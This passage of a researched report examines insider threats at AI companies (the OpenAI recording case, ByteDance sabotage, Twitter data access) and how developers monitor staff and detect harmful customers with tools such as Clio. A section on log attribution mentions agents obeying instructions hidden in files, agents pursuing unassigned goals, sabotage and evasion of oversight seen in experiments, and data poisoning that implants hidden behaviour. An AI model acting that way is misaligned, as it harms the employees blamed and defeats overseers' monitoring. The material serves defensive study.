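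Prosecutors say the recording went on for much longer than the two days the discovered device had been in place. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a prosecutor told the court in November that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. According to Antena 3, prosecutors say that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and had more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. If they are right, OpenAI missed the recording for most of the month. Camera footage of an employee near a conference room is of little use until someone has a reason to ask why he was there.

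### The defence and the bail rulings

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His first lawyer, William Pernik, said the allegations were out of character and that the defence would investigate "who was responsible". Pernik also objected to the attention paid to Alfozan's birthplace, which he said "is not evidence of anything", according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Antena 3 reports that his later lawyers described his actions as those of an overly curious tinkerer with no worse purpose.

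The charge concerns the recording, and a person can intend to record a conversation without intending to pass it to anyone. The charge therefore leaves open whether Alfozan, if he made the recordings, wanted them for a foreign government, a future employer or himself.

Senior officials spoke more confidently when the government announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred to protecting American technology from "foreign threats", and the local US attorney spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology". In November, however, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel. A few days later, the prosecutor Nick Parker told the court that there was evidence of trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The two statements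 do not necessarily conflict, because an engineer can have such material without having stolen it.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would flee. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November, Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor, a curfew and a ban on leaving the court's district.

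The defence treated the lack of espionage evidence as a reason for release. Prosecutors replied that the defence's request seemed to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises reporting by CNBC. On 25 November, prosecutors asked a federal judge to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's Saudi connections gave him an incentive to leave the country. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that the court was to consider the prosecutors' request on 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

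### The ByteDance intern

Much less public information exists about sabotage. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. It denied that the interference had affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also said that social media posts had seriously exaggerated the damage by claiming that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

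ByteDance said in a later internal notice, reported by Chinese media, that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It also said he had denied responsibility after his dismissal. In November, ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The court accepted the case, a procedural step that did not mean it agreed with the claim.

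The alleged motive is familiar from insider cases, but it would have been a poor way to find this intern, because research teams often argue over access to processors and few of the people who lose those arguments damage their colleagues' work. The interference would also have been hard to recognise at first, because training runs fail or give disappointing results for many reasons, including hardware faults and honest programming mistakes. A team would have to rule these out before treating a failed run as evidence against anyone.

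ByteDance's account does not establish which failure first made the team suspicious, how long the interference continued after that, or how investigators linked the code to the intern, so other companies can learn little from the case about which signals to look for. The case is good evidence that at least one AI developer took deliberate interference by an insider seriously enough to dismiss the intern and sue him.

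### User data at Twitter

In 2019, US prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of using their access to help Saudi Arabia obtain private information about its critics. Alzabarah allegedly looked at the data of more than 6,000 users, including network addresses and dates of birth that could help identify and locate dissidents, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case Released on Bond*. Abouammo allegedly accessed the data of only two users. Alzabarah left the United States in 2015 and has not stood trial.

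Behaviour analytics might well flag an employee who opens thousands of unrelated accounts, but would be much less likely to flag one who opens two. Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East, so he had an ordinary reason to deal with prominent accounts there. The number of records a person opens is a poor guide to the harm, since a government may want to find only one critic.

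A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other offences. Twitter's access logs could show that he had accessed an account, but the evidence that he did so for a foreign government came from a luxury watch and large bank transfers linked to a Saudi official.

Abouammo's case is also a reason not to read too much into Alfozan's release. By the end of November 2019, four federal judges had ordered Abouammo's release before trial, mainly because he had a family in the country and had not tried to flee. At a bail hearing, a judge considers the risk of flight and danger to others, so a defendant who is released may still be guilty. For the same reason, Tse's refusal of bail in October did not show that Alfozan was a spy.

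### Hindsight and the missing innocent colleagues

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of an unfamiliar historical conflict. Those he told about a particular outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Investigators who write up an insider case already know who the culprit was, and cannot easily set that knowledge aside.

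According to Antena 3, Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and hosted a round table in San Francisco that the Saudi minister attended. In mid-September, a colleague might also have known that he was about to take parental leave with a new baby. It would not have been surprising if he took an interest in his employer's dealings with his own country. All these facts look sinister next to a hidden recorder, but most of them would also fit an engineer who was proud of his connections and wanted his family to meet his son. Treating them as suspicious in advance would have meant treating his nationality as a signal, which would be unfair to many innocent staff.

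Case studies also leave out the innocent colleagues who did the same things. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff has five thieves, and four of them asked an internal AI tool about meetings they weren't invited to. If 400 of the 4,995 innocent employees also did this, the signal would have a likelihood ratio of about 10, and an employee who showed it would have about a 1% chance of being a thief. If 4,000 innocent employees did it, the signal would not help distinguish thieves from innocent employees. Someone who studied only the five thieves would see the same 80% rate in both cases.

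A company could fill this gap by counting how often ordinary staff make such queries, upload files to personal accounts or spend months abroad. It would need to do this before it had a suspect, with the same definitions it would later use in an investigation. Otherwise an analyst could choose the definition that makes the suspect look unusual. For example, "asked about meetings with Saudi officials" describes far fewer employees than "asked about meetings he did not attend", and an analyst who didn't know about Alfozan would be unlikely to think of the narrower version.

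Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample of insider threats, because they include only insiders whose actions were discovered. Ding allegedly spoke about his company at an investor conference, and whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI left it where staff could find it during a routine check. An insider who made neither mistake might never appear in a court record. The frequency of a signal among known cases is therefore a poor estimate of how often a detector would catch insiders. Monitoring tools might have caught Ding or Alfozan earlier, but there is no way to tell from these cases alone how many others the same tools would miss.

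The courts' decisions suggest that conduct is easier to prove than the purpose behind it. Google's records showed which files had left its network and when, and the jury's theft verdict stood. The espionage verdict failed over what Ding had in mind about the Chinese government when he copied the files. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case have hundreds of recordings but had not charged him with acting for anyone else by late November. Abouammo's conviction shows that a foreign purpose can be proved, but most of the evidence for it was of a kind that an employer does not hold and would usually have no right to collect.

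An employer often doesn't need to establish intent, which prosecutors found difficult. Prosecutors alleged that Ding's conduct broke his employment agreement and Google's code of conduct, and those breaches wouldn't depend on which country he hoped to benefit. Hiding a recorder in a conference room would justify dismissal even if the employee was only curious. Intent matters more when the conduct is ambiguous, as it was when Ding told Google's investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work.

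## How do AI companies look for threats among their own staff?

AI companies publish very little about how they monitor their staff. Most of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements, a criminal indictment and press reports that rely on unnamed employees. These sources indicate that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic look for unusual activity in employees' records and hire investigators to follow it up. They don't show how often that activity turns out to be a real threat. The guidance from CISA and Carnegie Mellon covers many more kinds of record than any of the three companies has confirmed using.

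### What the companies have disclosed

The fullest account of an AI company monitoring its staff is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding for stealing trade secrets from Google. It describes Google's monitoring because, to convict Ding, prosecutors had to show that the company had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Google logged file transfers to services such as Dropbox. It gathered badge times, login addresses and authentication records in one database, which software and analysts regularly checked. If an employee's badge and login appeared in different places, the system alerted a security team. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, such as China and Iran. Both Google and the prosecutors had an interest in making these measures sound thorough. Despite the measures, Ding uploaded files for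 almost a year.

OpenAI was advertising for insider-threat investigators by January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. Its advertisement for an *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* mentions behaviour analytics. Its advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists threats ranging from abuse of access and theft of intellectual property to "novel risks emerging within AI infrastructure", which it does not specify.

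Anthropic wants its investigators to be able to question people as well as read logs. In its job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence*, the company asks for at least five years of experience in investigative interviews and familiarity with behaviour analytics and data-loss-prevention software. The investigators also use Claude to speed up their work. In an August 2026 version of the advertisement, *Insider Risk Investigator*, Anthropic adds sorting alerts from custom detectors to the role and asks for people who make "sound decisions with incomplete information". Google has also advertised for an analyst to check security tickets for anomalous behaviour, in *Insider Risk Analyst, gTech Risk*.

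A job advertisement is good evidence that a company wants to do something, but weaker evidence that it already does it or does it well. None of these advertisements includes an alert count or a false positive rate.

OpenAI has also reportedly used its own models to look for leakers. *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, The Decoder's summary of an article in The Information, says the security team gives a published news story to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model then finds files or channels containing the leaked information and lists who had access to them. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The claim seems more plausible since the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, when OpenAI said it had used internal models to identify the person behind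 a hidden recorder, although that was a different kind of search.

Even if the leak tool works as the source described, it can only produce a list of candidates. Suppose a news story contains three internal details and 12 employees had access to all of them. The leaker could be any of the 12, or a colleague who heard about the project from one of them. The list is shorter when fewer people have access, and OpenAI had already begun restricting projects to staff with specific clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

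### The signals and their innocent explanations

File transfers are the most obvious signal of theft. Monitoring software can record a file's name, size and destination, and a transfer to a personal cloud account usually deserves more attention than one to a company laptop. But people also copy files to prepare a handover, set up a new computer, work on a plane or keep their payslips before they leave. A large transfer is weaker evidence of theft at an AI company than at a bank, because engineers routinely move huge sets of training data and saved copies of unfinished models.

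Logins and badge scans can show that someone is working at an odd time or seems to be in two places at once, but either can have an innocent explanation. A parent may log in at midnight after the children are asleep, and an on-call engineer may have to restart a failed training run at three in the morning. A virtual private network, which sends a computer's traffic through a server elsewhere, can make an employee at her desk appear to be abroad. If a colleague holds the door for her, the badge system won't record her entry.

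Employees' questions to internal search tools and chatbots reveal more than file logs because they contain the person's own words. Prosecutors cite Alfozan's alleged queries about meetings with Saudi officials, but they don't say whether OpenAI screened such queries routinely or read them only after it had a suspect. Innocent employees also look up projects and meetings that don't concern them, because they are new, curious, preparing a presentation or thinking of changing teams.

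For detecting sabotage, the most relevant records are changes to code and training data. An analyst might look for changes outside a person's own project, changes that skipped the usual tests, or edits that turned off logging. An engineer could innocently do all three while making an urgent repair, helping another team, or running an experiment and forgetting to undo it. Of the companies' public statements, only OpenAI's vague reference to AI infrastructure comes close to describing this kind of monitoring.

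Personnel events include resignations, missed promotions, disputes and poor performance reviews. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI work with the personnel department, but the companies' job advertisements for these roles don't mention the automatic review of departing staff that Carnegie Mellon recommends. Such a review would cover many innocent people at AI companies, because employees often move between competitors, but the concern behind it is reasonable. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint describes litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that departing employees took confidential files, and a similar claim by xAI against an engineer who joined OpenAI.

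A person's outside interests may include a second job, shares in a competitor or contacts with a foreign government. OpenAI advertised for an *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, a listing that has since closed, to search social media, news and public records for signs of insider risk and foreign involvement in theft. Such a search might have turned up Ding's undeclared companies. It would also turn up relatives abroad, volunteer software projects, conference talks and side businesses that a manager had approved. It would find more of these for employees with foreign families than for their colleagues, whatever their intentions.

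Colleagues may notice warning signs that logs don't record. According to Mint, OpenAI warns staff in training sessions about strangers who befriend them to learn about their work, including one who struck up conversations at a playground. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards and to avoid wearing the company's logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Such training probably makes staff report more real approaches, but it may also make them report more colleagues who are ill, grieving, awkward or unpopular. For example, hearing about a Saudi engineer's arrest may make staff more suspicious of a foreign colleague who asks about a meeting.

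### How behaviour analytics builds a case

Behaviour analytics begins with a baseline, a description of what is normal for each person. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) trains a program only on activity that contains no misconduct, to teach it what ordinary behaviour looks like. Researchers who simulate staff activity know which of it is innocent, but a company can only assume its past records are clean. If an insider has been copying files all year, the theft becomes part of the baseline. A new employee has no baseline, so the software has to use one based on people in similar jobs.

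The invented engineer in the earlier example copied 400 files in her last two weeks before joining a competitor. Over the previous six months, she had copied an average of 60 files every two weeks, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 40. Her 400 files are therefore 8.5 standard deviations above her own average.

The software then compares her with her peers. Her team is about to release a product, and its other members copied an average of 150 files each in the same fortnight, with a standard deviation of 100, so her count is only 2.5 standard deviations above their average. She also logged in six times after 10 p.m., which is unusual for her but close to normal for the team that fortnight.

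The imaginary company scores these departures by averaging the two comparisons for each signal. It caps each comparison at 5 so that one extreme count can't determine the result, and adds 2 points for a resignation.

| Record | Her usual fortnight | Peers this fortnight | Her last fortnight | Departure from own average / from peers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files copied | 60 (standard deviation 40) | 150 (100) | 400 | 8.5, capped at 5 / 2.5 | 3.75 |
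| Logins after 10 p.m. | 2 (1.6) | 5 (2) | 6 | 2.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Resignation | None | Not compared | Yes | Fixed score | 2 |
| Total | | | | | 7.25 |

The company opens a case at 6 points, so it flags her. Without the resignation she would have scored 5.25, and no analyst would have looked at her files. But all three signals may come from an ordinary handover, and the total isn't adjusted for that overlap.

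Next, the software merges the records into a case. Her laptop and the company network may each have logged the same 400 copies under different account names, and unless the software matches the two sets of records, it will count each copy twice. It also has to choose what period to examine. Each of her daily totals might look unremarkable on its own, but if the software examines a whole year at once, the last fortnight would be hard to pick out among the ordinary ones.

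The analyst who receives the case can consider information that the scores left out. Suppose 380 of the 400 files belong to the project the employee is handing over, and her manager confirms that he asked for them. The other 20 describe another team's training methods. She had permission to read them but had never opened them before, and her manager can't explain why she would need them. The analyst's remaining question is about these 20 files, but the software would not have flagged the employee if she had copied only those.

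Some systems reduce false positives by requiring several kinds of evidence before they confirm a case. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in a simulated organisation with eight malicious insiders. A basic version of the system wrongly confirmed an average of 33.7 cases per run. Requiring several kinds of evidence reduced this to 0.2, but confirmation took longer.

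Requiring two kinds of signal can also make a system miss some insiders altogether. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated a careless employee whose only lapse was leaving passwords and other credentials in notes accompanying his code. A system with this requirement would never send his case to an analyst, however many passwords he left. Flynt concludes that companies need different thresholds for different kinds of threat.

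### The critical-path model

A company that adds points for a resignation or a missed promotion relies on a theory of why people turn against their employers. One influential theory is the critical-path model, which Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in 2015 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In this model, harm usually comes at the end of a sequence. A person starts with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or serious trouble getting along with others. Stressors follow, perhaps a divorce, debts or a demotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, for example by making threats or violating security rules. Finally, the organisation responds badly, by ignoring the behaviour or punishing it in a way that deepens the grievance.

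Suppose a researcher with a history of quarrels loses his project to a rival and starts sending angry messages. His manager cuts him out of meetings but leaves his access to the training code unchanged. Under the model, the manager has made sabotage more likely, whereas talking to the researcher about the lost project or helping him find another might have made it less likely. One attraction of the model is that an employer can help someone under stress without first deciding whether he is dangerous.

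The evidence for the model is much weaker than its popularity suggests. The model came from studies of people who had already done harm. These studies, like the Carnegie Mellon collection, leave out loyal employees who also had debts and difficult personalities.

The missing numbers greatly affect how many of the flagged employees would be harmful. Suppose that among 5,000 employees, 20% have some predisposition, 30% are under serious stress and 5% behave in a worrying way. If these were independent, about 15 innocent people would show all three. If five harmful employees also did, the company would have a list of 20 names, a quarter of them correct, which is far better than the hypothetical detectors discussed earlier. But stress often causes the worrying behaviour, and a person with few friends at work may find stress harder to bear, so more innocent people would probably show all three.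 If 150 did, only about 3% of the names would be correct.

The last step on the path, a poor response by the employer, is especially hard to test. Once an insider has done harm, almost anything the employer did beforehand looks like a poor response. If an employer supports a troubled employee and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the support prevented harm or the employee was never going to cause any. A convincing test would score staff by fixed criteria, hide the scores from their managers and compare the scores with what the staff did over several years. If one employee in a thousand intended harm, the study would need tens of thousands of staff to include a few dozen cases. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

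The model also fits some insiders badly. A North Korean operative who takes a remote job under a stolen identity doesn't need a demotion or a grievance to steal, and may be an exemplary employee until the theft. Flynt's simulation includes a similar contrast. Its disgruntled employee writes passive-aggressive messages and looks at other departments' records but doesn't send any data out, while its malicious employee deliberately keeps his messages neutral as he copies files. An analyst who looked mainly for resentment would investigate the disgruntled employee instead of the malicious one.

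### Test results on simulated staff

Companies rarely share records of real insiders, so researchers usually test their detection programs on simulated records. The most widely used dataset is Carnegie Mellon's CERT, which contains the logins, emails, file copies and web visits of an imaginary company's staff. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 covers 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million activities. Experts planted 7,316 abnormal activities among these and assigned them to 70 employees. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees, including 99 offenders.

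Published scores on the CERT dataset are often very high. Many are F1 scores, which combine precision and the detection rate into one number that reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Flynt cites a comparison in which existing methods averaged 0.99. He also cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that reached 0.894 on release 6.2, the strongest result he knows of on that release. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin report 96.61% accuracy on several releases combined.

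These results are hard to compare because some researchers classify each activity, while others classify a session, a day or a whole person. Accuracy is also misleading when harm is rare. Only about 1 in 4,500 activities in release 4.2 is abnormal, so a program that never flagged anything would classify more than 99.9% of activities correctly.

Results counted per person are more relevant to an employer. Kausar and colleagues tested their system on 252 of the simulated employees in release 4.2 over 501 days. It found 81.4% of the offenders, and 57.6% of the people it identified were offenders. Those percentages fit if the group included all 70 planted offenders and the system found 57 of them and wrongly identified 42 innocent people. In that case, more than a quarter of the people in the test were offenders, and the false positive rate was about 23%. At the invented company with 5,000 staff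 and five offenders, the same rates would produce four correct identifications and about 1,150 false ones.

The high share of offenders is therefore one reason tests on CERT make detectors look better than they are. Even in the full release 4.2, 7% of the employees are offenders, and Elbasheer and Akinfaderin call it a "dense" dataset. Researchers sometimes make the problem worse by choosing a smaller sample. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) used ten randomly chosen employees from one release and 29 insiders from another. A test on known insiders can show whether a program separates their harmful activity from their ordinary work, but not how often it would wrongly flag their colleagues.

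Detectors also learn to recognise planted offenders more easily than real ones. The simulation's writers script what each insider does, and a program trained on some of the scripts may recognise the rest. *MambaITD* (2025) divides its data into daily sessions, then uses 80% for training and 20% for testing. Unless researchers keep each employee's sessions together, the same offender can appear in both sets. The study also generates artificial examples of the rare harmful sessions for training. This is standard practice for rare events, but it adds variations on the same scripts and no new kinds of insider. *Insight-LLM* trains on data from 2010 and tests on data from 2011, which is closer to how a company would use a detector.

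The simulated innocent staff may inflate the detectors' scores even more. Real employees change teams, get new laptops, care for sick relatives and work strange hours before a deadline. A simulation includes these things only if its designers thought of them. The CERT activity also dates from 2010 and 2011, and the dataset lacks, for example, Slack conversations and AI agents that read thousands of files on an employee's behalf.

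Detection methods score lower on newer simulations. In the comparison that Flynt cites, the methods that averaged 0.99 on CERT averaged 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a 2025 dataset in which language models play the staff and the attackers. Flynt's own dataset contains 2,904 records over 51 days, 106 of them from its three offenders. He gave it to ten language models, and eight of them tied with an F1 score of 0.80 at the first stage, when they picked out suspicious activity. Models with the same score for their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how much innocent activity they had flagged earlier. Three offenders are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the test shows that a model can score well on its final verdicts after flagging a lot of innocent activity.

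A company could estimate a detector's false positive rate more realistically by running it on its own staff, as long as few of them were real thieves. But it would learn less about the detection rate from mock thefts.

### Why sabotage is harder to detect than theft

Data theft usually involves moving data somewhere it doesn't belong. But sabotage can consist of actions that are part of the saboteur's job, such as editing code, choosing training data or changing settings, so the record of a harmful change looks just like that of a useful one.

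Suppose an engineer changes a filter that removes duplicate examples from training data. One faulty line makes the filter also remove many of the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Three weeks later, testers notice that the new model refuses less often. They have to rule out a dozen other changes before they find the faulty line. They then know what happened, but not whether it was deliberate, because an honest engineer could easily have written the same line.

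Innocent mistakes are far more common than sabotage. If engineers at a company make 2,000 changes a week and 1% of them harm a model or a training run, they cause about 1,000 harmful changes a year by accident. If a saboteur adds one more, a reviewer who finds a harmful change has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found the sabotage. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as a message about the plan, a test result that the engineer saw and concealed, or a series of mistakes that all weaken the same safeguard, although an engineer who works on that safeguard every day could make such a series by accident.

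Poisoned training data can be even harder to trace. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious sign of tampering. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give hidden behaviour to models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). A detector that looks for unusual volume would probably miss 250 documents added to a collection of millions.

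### Whose act does a log record?

Investigators of theft or sabotage have to work out who was using an account, and software can get this wrong. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker tricks a colleague over the phone and then logs in as him, so the login is recorded under the victim's name. Flynt describes two groups of models, divided by performance. All of them detected the attack, but the weaker group blamed the victim, while the stronger group cleared him. To clear him, a model had to connect the phone call with the login that followed, even though the two records belonged to different people.

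AI agents make it harder to tell who took an action because they often use an employee's own login. Banerjee and Aarne mention that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. An engineer may have typed a change made under her name, asked an agent to make it, or never seen it. If her account deleted part of a safety-training dataset overnight, the log might not show whether she or an agent did it.

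| Possible explanation | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| She deleted the data herself | Activity on her keyboard, with no agent running |
| She told an agent to delete it | Her instructions to the agent |
| The agent misunderstood a harmless request | Her instructions and the agent's record of its steps |
| The agent obeyed instructions that someone else had hidden in a file | The files it read before the deletion |
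| The agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it | Its record of steps, and similar behaviour in later tests |
| Someone had stolen her login | An unfamiliar device or network address |

Only the first two explanations mean that she intended the deletion, and even then she may have believed the data was obsolete. An ordinary access log can't distinguish most of the six. To tell them apart, a company would have to log agents' actions under their own identities, keep the instructions employees give them, and store both records where neither the employee nor the agent can alter them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging for AI developers, but it helps here only if the logs record the agent separately from the person.

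The fifth explanation falls outside most insider-threat programmes. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) notes that most US government definitions of an insider refer to a person. It argues that agencies should treat AI models with privileged access as possible insiders and monitor them continuously, because models in experiments have sabotaged tasks and tried to get around oversight. It also cautions that a model that does this in an artificial test won't necessarily do it in real use. Still, the possibility that a model took a harmful action under an employee's name is a reason for investigators not to assume that the action reflects her intent.

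Agents also distort the baselines that behaviour analytics depends on. An engineer who starts using one may appear to open ten times as many files as before and to work through the night. If the software flags her, it will probably flag everyone else who adopts the tool. If the company raises the threshold to avoid these false positives, an employee can copy more files by hand without being noticed. Separate baselines for people and agents would help, but an employee could still use an agent to steal and then claim it misunderstood her. Unless the company had kept her instructions to the agent, it would have little evidence to confirm or refute that claim.

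## How do AI companies find harmful customers among millions of accounts?

AI companies run automatic checks on large amounts of customer activity, and their staff then investigate the few accounts that look most suspicious. They found many of the harmful accounts they have described through evidence outside any single conversation, such as a network address shared with other accounts or a tip from another company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its whole process. Anthropic has explained parts of its detection system, while OpenAI's reports mainly cover what its investigators learned about users already under investigation.

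### From sign-up to investigation

A provider can look for warning signs before a customer sends any requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, mentions randomly generated email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that hide the user's location. Many innocent people use these too, for example to avoid spam or because their employer routes all its traffic through another country. OpenAI also looks at where users connect from. It does not allow access from China, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says that the users the company banned had used virtual private networks to get around this.

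A classifier can check each question as it arrives, and the model's answer, for signs of harm. Anthropic has documented classifiers for dangerous biology, weapons development and illicit distillation, which can block a request as well as flag it. OpenAI's case reports mention requests that its models refused. But a check that judges one exchange at a time will probably let through all forty chemistry questions that the customer in the earlier example sent over three weeks.

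Even a large operation can look harmless at this stage. According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

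The provider can later examine a customer's stored requests together, unless it has agreed not to keep them. Anthropic has described two tools for this, Clio and hierarchical summarisation. OpenAI's published cases draw on users' past requests and uploaded documents, so its investigators can evidently read stored activity too.

Both companies also look for links between accounts. The chemistry customer's payment card or network address might appear on other accounts, including some the provider has already banned. Links can show that seemingly unrelated accounts belong to one network, but they also flag accounts that nobody has used for harm. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of armed drones. The group had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

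Finally, a person reads the conversations. At Anthropic, only a few designated staff may do this. An investigator might find that the chemistry customer had uploaded a course syllabus with the twelfth question, or had asked how to keep a purchase secret. Either would be much stronger evidence of the customer's intent than the questions themselves. Without such evidence, the investigator has to decide with little more information than the classifier had.

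### How Clio groups conversations

Clio is a system for finding patterns across many users, including kinds of misuse that nobody thought to look for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private details. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
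2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard statistical method then groups the conversations whose numbers are close together. Two users can land in the same group without having used any of the same words.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
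4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that could still identify someone.
5. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse on a map.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep.

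When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the fourth step and keeps small groups in the results. Otherwise, a criminal with five accounts would not show up. Authorised staff can also trace a group back to the accounts in it. Privacy protections are therefore weaker in these searches, which can lead to bans, than in Clio's other uses.

In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that had all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff looked into the accounts, concluded that one operation was using them to produce spam, and removed them. A marketing course that gave 200 students the same exercise could produce a similar group, so the group was only a reason to investigate. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's results.

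In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for sorting conversations by topic, but it doesn't measure how many harmful networks Clio finds. The artificial conversations were probably also tidier than real ones, in which people change the subject and leave things unexplained. A separate test of the version with all its privacy protections, on 5,000 real conversations, found no private information in the final summaries.

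Clio has also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags. Across groups of conversations, the correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications, programmers with security questions, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also missed some forbidden material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

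Those percentages are the closest thing to a detection rate in any of these publications, but they cover only two kinds of fiction, and some conversations in each group may not have broken any rule. The comparison also treats the Claude model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers both make.

Clio is early work, and Tamkin and colleagues call its output preliminary. They say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it needs many similar conversations to form a pattern. If the chemistry customer is a poisoner working alone, Clio would probably group the questions with many students' homework questions.

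### Summaries of summaries

Hierarchical summarisation examines one user's activity in depth. Anthropic developed it after releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a web page might come from someone testing the page or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking visitors' clicks. The difference becomes clear only over many requests, but a model can't read a long record of computer use all at once.

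Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a method that summarises user activity in two stages. First, a model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of words and word fragments, into a few hundred. Each summary records what the user seemed to want and whether the interaction had real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries and writes a report on the user's overall activity. The report rates how harmful the activity appears and cites examples so that a reviewer can check the original requests.

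One such report could easily cover all forty of the chemistry customer's questions. It might note that, in order, they follow the steps for making a single compound, which no individual question reveals. But Anthropic usually summarises one account at a time. If the questions came from forty accounts, the experimental detectors that link sessions would have to find the connection.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the activity was harmful. At that rate, a report built on 300 summaries could include about a dozen that were too inaccurate for that purpose. A few errors may not matter when a user has clicked on thousands of advertisements, but they could matter a lot if the suspicion rests on two or three requests.

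The evidence that the second-stage reports are reliable is weaker. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable" in practice and say they measured precision and the detection rate against human judgement, but they give no figures. Reviewers opened the original requests only if they agreed that the report looked suspicious. This procedure can expose false positives, but not harmful users whose reports looked innocent.

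Sumers and colleagues present the method as early research. Its best result was probably flagging attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, although the instructions had not specifically mentioned them. Apart from misuse by people testing the system, the worst they found was a limited amount of advertising spam, so the method had not yet been tested on many dangerous users.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

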